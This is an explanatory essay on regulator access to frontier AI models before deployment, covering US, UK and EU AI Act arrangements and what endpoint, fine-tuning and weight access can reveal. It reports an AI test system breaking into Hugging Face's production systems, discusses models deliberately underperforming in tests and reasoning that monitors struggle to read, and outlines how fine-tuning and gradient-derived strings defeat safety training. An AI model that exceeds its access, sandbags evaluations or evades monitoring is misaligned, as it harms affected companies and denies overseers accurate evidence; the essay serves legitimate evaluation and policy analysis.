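# Does Regulator Access to Frontier AI Models Before Deployment Assure Safety?

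## What pre-deployment access is and what it would have to show

Pre-deployment access means that the developer of an AI model lets a government body or an outside evaluator examine the model before customers or the public can use it. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. The practice began with voluntary commitments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) recounts that under President Biden the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the US Commerce Department. That division became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since changed its name again. Anthropic submits its systems before deployment to both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. By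 the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were asking for something firmer than voluntary commitments, while critics warned that government review would slow the industry down without making anyone safer.

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with arbitrary values and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text and practice problems, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour themselves and cannot reliably determine it by inspecting the file, so people learn what a new model does mostly by trying it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, look at its internal activity and train it further, which is why the leading developers guard the file closely.

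Most users reach a model through an endpoint, a network address that receives a message and returns the model's output while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators often get the same access, perhaps with some of the filters turned off. They can learn much more from the weights or the company's internal records, but those are harder to get.

### From request to report

Suppose a government team wants to know whether an unreleased model could help an amateur break into company networks. The team asks for access, or the developer offers it, and they agree on which version the team will test, for how long, and who may read the findings. The developer then opens an endpoint through which the team can query the model. The team builds a practice network with known security flaws, connects the model to ordinary hacking tools, and counts how many of the flaws the model exploits.

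A low score on the first day of testing means little, because the model may have failed only because it lacked a better prompt or a tool. The team therefore spends much of its time on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. It compares the final score with those of earlier models and human professionals, then tells the developer the results and writes a report. The developer may strengthen a safeguard, delay the release or change nothing. The public may learn only what fits in a paragraph of the system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a model it releases.

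Testing has to fit the time available. Under an American executive order of June 2026, participating developers give the government up to thirty days with any model that crosses a classified threshold of cyber capability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar window for a new standards body, which would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Reports differ on whether thirty days would be a minimum or a maximum under his plan. Fortune (2026) reports that companies would submit models "at least" thirty days before release, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations both say "up to" thirty, which is probably right. The difference matters because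 a thirty-day maximum would allow a test lasting only an afternoon.

Even a generous access window comes late in the model's development. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing effort in 2023, describes frontier AI evaluation in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) as largely an end-of-line test on a product that ships every six months. He compares it with chipmaking, where a manufacturer that tests a silicon wafer only at the end of the line learns only that it failed, but one that measures at every step learns which step went wrong while there is still time to act.

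### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A regulator who asks whether a model is safe could be asking any of several questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

The example above was about capability, meaning what the model can do when someone who knows how to use it pushes hard. If the model gets through the practice network, it has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that this team did not get it through with the tools and days it had.

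How a model tends to behave is a separate matter from what it can do. A model might be able to deceive its users or exceed its instructions but hardly ever do so, or do so only in circumstances that no tester thought to set up. In the summer of 2026, a test meant to measure a system's cyber capabilities led to a more alarming discovery about its behaviour. The system, which ran on OpenAI's models, exploited a security loophole to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Taylor writes that Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, and that OpenAI took another five days to realise its own test was the source.

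The regulator also wants to know how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, or mitigations, which include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who the user is, and security for the weights. Finding out requires a tester who behaves like an attacker. Safeguards matter more as models improve, because a model that can't help with a cyberattack doesn't need to be stopped from helping. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy, and gave access to a small group of companies for defensive work. Whether the model was safe then depended on who could reach it and what they could get it to do, which further tests of its hacking skill could not have established.

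### Assurance and comfort

Safety assurance means justified confidence that a model's risks are acceptable. A check can justify that confidence only if it would probably give a different result for an unsafe model (detection) and someone can act on the result (action).

Car crash tests do well on both. The US road safety agency runs cars into walls with dummies strapped inside, and a car with a weak frame crumples, so the result depends on how well the car holds up in a crash. The agency publishes the results and can act on them because it sets national standards.

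A tester might ask a chatbot for help making a pathogen and record a pass when it refuses. A model with no knowledge of pathogens might refuse, but so might one with extensive knowledge that had been trained to decline such requests. A user who phrased the request more cleverly might get the full recipe from the second model. The refusal is therefore some evidence of how the model responds to blunt requests, but almost none about the model's knowledge of pathogens.

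No test catches everything, and outsiders may not have the details they need to judge how much a test would catch. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials with the document may know exactly what its tests would catch, but everyone else has to take their word for it. One reason for secrecy is that a published test shows an adversary what to evade. Taylor answers that cryptographers settled the same dispute decades ago by publishing their algorithms and letting everyone attack them. That argument may apply better to testing methods than to individual test questions, which a developer could train on.

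The main proposals differ sharply on what action can follow an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework cannot block a deployment, while under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one that fails. The "someone" in the definition could also be a developer who would actually hold back a release after a bad result, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But if a regulator relies on this, public safety depends on the developer's willingness to wait, which no test of the model can measure.

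A check can reassure people even when it fails to detect problems. The classic account of how this happens, from accounting research, is Power's (1997) *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. It examines the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when the practice spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and technology. Power attributes this growth more to political demands for accountability than to any proof that audits worked. He argues that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than its work. For example, they may check whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations, but not how the operations went. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Outsiders take comfort from the certificate and seldom learn what the auditor could have missed, and when a scandal occurs anyway,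 the usual remedy is more auditing.

Power was not accusing auditors of fraud. People can perform a ritual in good faith, and it can do some good, for instance by making a company keep proper records. Power later revisited the thesis in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), which its abstract calls a "personal and self-critical account". The thesis works better as a suspicion to check case by case than as a law about all inspection.

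Procedural comfort is reassurance from the fact that a check took place, regardless of what the check could have detected. One way to identify it is to ask whether the evaluators would have written the same report if the model had been dangerous.

Poor detection is arguably a worse problem for a regulator than weak powers. A team that finds a serious flaw but can only send a letter has still learned something, and may embarrass the developer into fixing it. When an agency can refuse a release but has only crude tests, customers, insurers and other governments may trust its approval and become less careful.

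### The case for access and the case against

The case for access starts from a conflict of interest. The people who know most about a new model stand to gain from releasing it, so somebody without that stake ought to examine it too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they select. Government testing is already under way, so "entirely" is too strong, but the description fits much of what the public gets to read. Developers have also argued for outside testing, as Anthropic did in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), two years before Mythos.

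Access before release also allows developers to correct faults while they still can, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer who expects outsiders to probe a model, and knows that they could stop its release, has a reason to fix problems before they arrive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government to have authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Officials who handle these systems also learn how they work, which they will need to know to write sensible rules or respond when something goes wrong. Taylor regrets that his small team in 2023 had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the laboratories, and he wants Congress to fund teams that can.

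Supporters of testing disagree about how much power testers should have. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power to block releases from the first day, while Hassabis would start with an industry-funded body and voluntary submissions. Under Hassabis's plan, the tests could become mandatory once they had proved useful. Taylor objects that this plan puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Before either plan, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed a government licence for wide deployment of frontier models. The AI Now Institute excerpts that paper beside a rebuttal by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson.

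In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that pre-deployment tests can show a model is safe. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and risks that researchers can bound, while a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters interacting with a nearly infinite range of inputs. If developers with full access cannot predict their own models' failures, he argues, a government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security", and start-ups will be less able to afford one than Anthropic or OpenAI. Carpenter (2024) is more sympathetic to drug-style approval but also thinks it would suit AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and partly because the harms are deeply uncertain.

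But Lyons also praises Anthropic for discovering the danger of Mythos through in-house testing. Tests can find a dangerous capability even though they cannot certify that none exists, so his argument counts much more against using tests to certify safety than against using them to look for dangers.

Daniel Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, objects mainly to the delay. He notes that developers release new models every few months, while the aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. The comparison is somewhat loaded because Hassabis envisions a thirty-day review, though Amodei did model his proposal on that regulator. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) adds that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. The Cato Institute likewise expects officials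 to use review to punish companies they dislike.

Pre-deployment access also creates a security risk, which neither Castro nor Lyons raises. Each additional person or site with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it. The more useful forms of access are also more dangerous if stolen. Testing itself can also do harm, as it did to Hugging Face.

Castro, however, supports access and objects to approval. He wants more money for CAISI and supports voluntary agreements that let it test advanced models. He observes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access; the harder question is what happens afterwards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Frazier of Lawfare favor a similar voluntary scheme to "kick the tires". But opponents of mandatory review disagree about how good the tests are. If the tests are as weak as Lyons believes,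 voluntary access will teach officials something about AI but little about whether a given model is safe. If they are good enough to be worth funding, as Castro believes, testing will eventually reveal a serious problem in a model whose developer still wants to release it, and a purely voluntary scheme would leave that decision to the developer.

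## Which governments can ask for access, and on what terms

A developer can legally refuse to give an American or British testing team access to a model. If it refuses the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the American scheme gives officials access before a model's release, while the Commission's power mostly begins once a model is available in Europe. The Commission may therefore be among the last to see a new model, even though it has the strongest legal claim on the developer.

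### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, began enforcing those rules on 2 August 2026.

The strictest rules cover models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability or impact. Because capability is hard to measure, regulators start with the amount of computation used in training. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model is presumed to belong in this group once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations if it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

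The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. Article 91 of the Act lets it request the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. In each request, it must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

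Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself only to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the documents have proved insufficient, or to investigate Union-wide systemic risks. In either case, the Office first consults a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A risk investigation might begin with a warning from the scientific panel. The panel has sixty independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must describe the facts and give reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually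 Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists such an alert as the trigger for a risk investigation, but Article 92 lets the Office investigate "in particular" after an alert, so it can also start without one.

Neither ground depends on a model's launch. Finishing a new model does not oblige a developer to have the Commission test it, and the Commission needs a reason each time it wants to run a test.

Article 92 only briefly describes what the developer must hand over, mentioning APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added the details in July 2026. Officials can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees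 have, and can ask for more.

The regulation also covers less obvious ways of obstructing a test, such as providing an endpoint so slow, or with such tight usage limits, that a test needing fifty thousand attempts would never finish. The Commission can set minimum speeds, and the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

Officials may also require the developer to turn off logging of their activity on the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This could matter a great deal for the quality of the evidence, because a company that can read the test questions can train the next version on them. Even if it doesn't, it learns what the regulator suspects. Testers rarely get this privacy through ordinary commercial access.

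The access must still be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and a developer could argue that it isn't. The Commission would have trouble justifying access to the weights if it only wanted to measure how often a chatbot refuses plainly worded harmful requests. It would have a much better case if it suspected that the model had a dangerous skill that further training could bring out.

Each decision sets its own deadline, and the developer must provide access by then and "without undue delay". A developer that needs longer can ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

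### What a refusal costs

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. A young developer with fast-growing revenue faces a smaller maximum relative to its current revenue, because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover.

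Commentaries disagree about the fine for refusing access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that withhold information or block an evaluation. Article 101 has no such lower tier and sets the same 3% ceiling for failing to provide access as for breaching the Act's main rules. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which applies them to companies that give misleading information to national authorities.

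If the maximum fine for refusing a test were much lower than for failing one, a developer with something to hide would have good reason to refuse. Because the maximum is the same for both, the developer cannot count on a smaller fine for refusing. However, the Commission weighs the gravity and duration of each infringement, and might still treat a refusal as the lesser offence.

A fine also takes time. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. New models arrive every few months, so a developer could replace the model before paying anything. Refusing access does not by itself take a model off the market, though Article 93 gives the Commission separate powers to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

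### What developers must report without being asked

Even if the Commission never sends a request, developers must notify it within two weeks of a model crossing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets before training, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold.

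In the notification, the developer must estimate the number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain the calculation. The developer may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can learn about a frontier model before it exists, but it mainly learns the model's size, measured in computing power, which does not show whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

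More useful information comes through the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories prepare a Model Report for each model with systemic risk before they place it on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects people to use it, including any part it plays in building, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must also describe the model's different versions and how their risks and safeguards differ. This helps address a common weakness of testing, which is that a result for one version may not hold for another.

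*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

If a company signs the Code, the Commission concentrates on whether it keeps to the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

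This makes sense for an office with limited time, but it means a developer's own report partly replaces an outside test. The Model Report describes for officials what the company did and found. If the company's tests were too weak to find a dangerous capability, even an honest report could omit it.

### Whether the power reaches an unreleased model

The Commission has no general right to test a wholly new model before its release, and nobody in Europe has to wait for clearance. In China, developers file with the authorities before a public launch. Press reports have described the Commission's new power as a check before launch, but the legal text supports this only for some models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, for example, says the Commission can demand evaluations "before regional release".

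The crucial term is "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the Union for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes offering it as a download, through an API or inside an app, whether free or paid.

Several parts of the EU AI Act tie its rules to the moment a model is placed on the market. The Act covers providers who place general-purpose models on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, adds that model providers' obligations apply once their models are on the market. It is hard to see how the Commission could use Article 92 to demand access to a "general-purpose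 AI model" before then, since the model would not yet meet the legal definition.

But the duty to notify counts against this reading. A developer may have to tell the Commission about a model before training is complete, so the Act must apply to unfinished models in at least some respects. The Commission goes further in its guidelines, where it treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and expects developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk from then on. It also warns companies outside the Code that requests for access may come "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

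Those guidelines are not law. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and a developer that refused to hand over a half-trained model would have a reasonable legal argument. For the training period, the Commission encourages "close informal cooperation", which suggests that it is not confident it could compel access.

The July regulation allows the Commission, in an emergency, to issue an interim order "preventing" a model from being made available. That wording suggests the order could come before a launch, but the Commission would first need an apparent breach of the Act, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements.

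There are still two situations in which the Commission could plausibly reach a model that the public has never used.

An update to a model already on the European market is one case in which the AI Office could ask to test a system before any customer uses it. Suppose a developer trained a model in late 2025, put it on sale in Europe, and now retrains it to be much better at finding security flaws. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the improved version would count as part of a model already on the market. This argument would not cover a model from a fresh training run, even if its abilities were almost the same. The broad definition can also help developers, because models that entered the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and that grace period covers them throughout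 their lifecycle.

The other is internal use. Developers often use a new model inside the company before they sell it, for instance to write the code for its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the leading internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones, which is longer than the American testing window.

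The argument for covering these models relies on the same recital. A developer that builds its own model into its own AI system, and puts that system into service, has legally placed the model on the market. A model that employees use as a coding agent is normally part of such a system, because it needs tools and permissions to work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* therefore argues that the model could come under the Act before it is released to customers.

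The argument has weak points. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission draws a similar distinction. A coding agent that writes much of the software behind a product sold in Europe may well be regulated, while an experimental model that only a few researchers use probably would not be. There must also be some link to the Union, which could be missing if all the engineers and their servers are in California. The analysis also considers a broader argument, that any use in the provider's own business amounts to placing a model on the market, but acknowledges that this would erase most of the difference between two terms the Act keeps separate.

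The Commission will probably find it easiest to get access to an update to a familiar model, and hardest to get access to a new model that nobody outside the laboratory has tried. These gaps are unfortunate for safety because the new model is more likely to have abilities that its developer did not expect.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission was asking for models before it had the power to require access. The Next Web reports that it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission got access without a legal order, but by then the companies that received Mythos in April had already had it for some time.

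Since August, the Commission has continued to prefer talking with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short question-and-answer page, it calls technical dialogues with them its "first tool of choice". It expects to intensify these dialogues and to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

There is a good case for informal talks. Engineers may be franker in a meeting than in a written answer that lawyers have checked, and talks can begin during training, when the Commission has the least power to make demands. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked hard questions or were satisfied too easily. Developers also choose how much to show, and they will take that choice more seriously if they think the Commission would send a formal demand.

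Civil-society groups pressed this point shortly before enforcement began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. But officials who want the weights of an American model also have to consider how the US government might react. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the Union of robbing American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

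The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. The office requested information under Article 91, not access to a model.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the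 most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, more than thirty companies received questions about copyright.

The question about outside evaluators is probably the most useful of these. A developer can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model even if the testers had only two days and an endpoint with every filter switched on. Knowing exactly what the evaluators could do would help officials judge how much weight to give the announcement. They would still be relying on the developer's account, but a false account could now lead to a fine.

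The document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without penalty, though it can be penalised for a misleading reply, and only a formal decision obliges it to answer. The procedure Euractiv describes looks similar, because a developer that doesn't reply receives another request and risks a fine only after that. The Act's text is stricter, since Article 91 says the developer "shall supply" the information and Article 101 lists any failure to comply as grounds for a fine. The Commission seems to have started more gently than the Act required.

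As of early December 2026, there had been no public report of an evaluation under Article 92. One could be under way in secret, since the European Commission has to protect confidential business information, but the AI Office still seems to be working out how to do the most demanding kind. These are "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The July regulation had already given the Commission a right to employee-level access. On 27 November, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The Office wanted advice on how long evaluators should stay, which logs and internal models they should see, and when a company could redact their findings.

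The Commission may still use the power after a slow start. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The comparison is encouraging about the Commission's willingness to investigate but less so about its speed, because frontier laboratories change the models they sell faster than platforms change their design.

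### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

The Commission can demand a review of a model, but in most cases only after release. The US government can review a model before release only if the laboratory agrees. The Next Web was therefore not quite right when it wrote in August that American laboratories faced two governments "demanding pre-release review".

The American arrangement, with its thirty-day window and classified cyber benchmark, rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The order does not require a licence, so a company can decline to take part and still release its model. It would not be fined, but it would risk displeasing a government that is also a large customer, which may be a strong incentive.

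Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular model should have gone to the government, and so cannot tell whether its developer skipped the test. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at finding software flaws might never meet it.

The terms of the tests are also secret, because the White House has refused to release the documents of its August framework. Secrecy is easy to defend for the test questions, but an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing how long testers usually get, whether they ever see the weights, or what a developer has promised to do if they find a serious problem.

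California and New York have passed binding laws that require developers to disclose information, but neither law gives officials a right to test a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. These laws can help a regulator catch a company that breaks its published promises, but a company's disclosures will not include a dangerous capability it has overlooked.

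Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. Developers give it access because they value its work, want good relations with the British government, or both. Leading American companies have given it access to unreleased models on this basis.

In September 2026, the US government asked developers to withhold models from the institute, which showed that the developers' agreement was not always enough to secure access. According to reports in October, Washington was reversing its position, so the interruption may have been brief, but the institute could do little in the meantime because it had no power to order access or impose fines. A British access law would have given it both powers, though a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments might still have obeyed the one with jurisdiction over its headquarters.

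## What an endpoint, the weights and the company's records each reveal

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to working on site at the company. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the type of access largely determines what an audit can find. As far as the public knew when they wrote, outside auditors of the leading models had done little more than send prompts and read the outputs. Casper and colleagues think such audits miss a good deal, and that people need to know what access the auditors had to interpret an audit properly.

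The main forms of access to a model can be roughly ranked from least to most extensive: a public endpoint, an endpoint without safeguards, the model's written reasoning and output probabilities, permission to retrain the model, and the weights themselves. Access to the company's records falls outside this ranking. Internal documents can show what the company trained the model to do, which an evaluator with only the weights may not know, but documents alone don't let an evaluator question the model.

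Take again the government team that is testing an unreleased model's hacking skill, and suppose that its practice network has forty known flaws.

### Asking the model questions

A public endpoint gives the team the same access as any customer. Suppose the model exploits three of the flaws and mostly refuses to try the rest. The team has a fair idea of what an amateur with the same account and similar patience could do, but it can't tell whether the other thirty-seven failures came from a lack of skill, a trained refusal, or a filter that blocked the request before the model received it. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can't use an endpoint to study a filter separately from the model behind it. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

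The developer can help a lot by turning off the filters and supplying a version of the model without trained refusals. If this version exploits twenty-two flaws, safeguards probably caused about nineteen of the earlier failures. The remaining eighteen are still ambiguous, because the team may have chosen poor tools or prompts. The team also has to take the developer's word that the two versions are otherwise the same, and the test doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined user.

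Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, though customers may see only a summary. A team that can read the full reasoning can often work out why an attempt failed. If the model spotted a flaw but then misread the output of a scanning tool, a better tool might let it succeed. If it never noticed the flaw, the team has more reason to think the model lacks the skill.

This only works if the written reasoning is what produced the answer. METR (2025) tested models on clues they could use only by reasoning in writing, and found that the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. That is encouraging, but it applies only to problems the model can't solve without writing anything down, and newer models can solve more problems that way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2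 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An innocent-looking transcript from one of these newer models is therefore weaker evidence than the same transcript from an older one.

Access to output probabilities can save a great deal of work. A language model produces text one piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece before one is chosen. An ordinary endpoint returns only the chosen piece. If a model agrees to write an attack once in every thousand attempts, a team that sees only text would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it agree. A team that sees the probabilities can check after a single attempt how likely the reply was to open with "Sure". An agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a working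 attack, so the team would still have to let some of those replies continue.

A team attacking the model can also use the probabilities to see which changes to a request bring it closer to success. If rewording a request raises the chance of agreement from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still refuse nearly every time, but the team can see that the new wording works better. Casper and colleagues class this as "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of the model's inner workings.

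### The case for stopping at the endpoint

Developers have an interest in limiting evaluators to the endpoint, and at least one has lobbied for it. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated, but Google was arguably right about source code. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and reveals little about what the model can do, because the abilities are in the weights.

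*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends endpoint access more carefully, arguing that it should be the minimum for any audit. Queries give more concrete evidence about a system than documents describing it, and the results match how it would behave in practice. The auditor can test new situations instead of relying on logs of old ones. The method also doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so a regulator could test models from five developers on the same practice network and compare their scores. Sharing an endpoint also creates less risk than sharing the weights.

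The case for relying on an endpoint is strong for questions about capability. The most direct way to find out whether a model can break into a network is to give it access to one and have it try. If it succeeds, nobody needs to study its internal activity to confirm the result. Criminals who rent the model will also have only an endpoint, usually with less time and worse tools than a government team. With the safeguards off, the reasoning visible and a few weeks of competent elicitation, a regulator can probably learn most of what it wants to know about a model's capabilities through an endpoint.

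The argument is weaker when the model fails the test, because testers have to guess which inputs matter. The model might also be underperforming on purpose, in which case asking more questions of the same kind may not help.

An attacker who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can retrain the model as well as query it. An endpoint test shows how the model behaves before any such retraining, which may be a poor guide to what it could do afterwards.

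### Retraining the model

The team can find out if it is allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. It might collect a few hundred worked solutions to hacking exercises, train the model on them, and repeat the test on the practice network. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments showing that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. The model already had the abilities, and the safety training had only made it less likely to use them.

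Suppose the retrained model exploits thirty-one flaws, nine more than the version without refusals. The team has to decide whether the model could already exploit those nine or learned to during retraining. A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a large new skill, especially if none resembles the nine flaws, but a million might. One check is to give a weaker model the same training. If it improves just as much, the skill probably came from the examples.

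The distinction doesn't matter if the developer plans to sell fine-tuning to customers or publish the weights, because anything a few hundred examples can add is then part of the risk of releasing the model.

The developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights by training the model on its own servers with the team's examples. OpenAI sold this as an ordinary service for GPT-3.5. But the developer can then see the examples, may filter them, and usually decides which training methods are available. If the fine-tuned model shows no improvement, the team can't easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or the training was too weak.

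### Reading the weights

Weight access removes most of those restrictions. The team can choose its own training method, observe internal activity as the model runs, and attack the model much more efficiently.

The efficiency comes from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each part of the input would raise the probability of some chosen output, such as the first line of a working exploit. With it, an attacker knows which parts of the input to change, and in which direction, instead of trying variations more or less blindly. This works best on images, where a pixel can be made very slightly brighter. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so attacks on language models need approximations, but they still work, and often produce gibberish that no human tester would have thought to type.

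A team without the weights can still use some of these attacks. Researchers have developed such strings on models with public weights and then used them successfully on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence that many endpoint attacks are indirect versions of attacks that use the weights. These results also mean that a developer can't protect its model from these attacks just by keeping the weights private.

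The team can change the model's internal activity directly to see whether any nearby state makes it attack. If none does, that gives stronger assurance than testing with prompts alone. But if one does, the state may be one that no real prompt could produce, so the team would need to look for a prompt that produces it before reporting a danger.

Internal activity might also reveal information that the model's answers leave out. The team could run the model on thousands of code samples, half of them with a security flaw, and train a simple classifier to tell the two halves apart using only the model's internal activity. If the classifier is right nearly every time, even on code that the model described as safe, then the model contains information that separates flawed code from sound code, and the team should be suspicious of its answers. The team still wouldn't know whether the model can use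 that information to break into a system.

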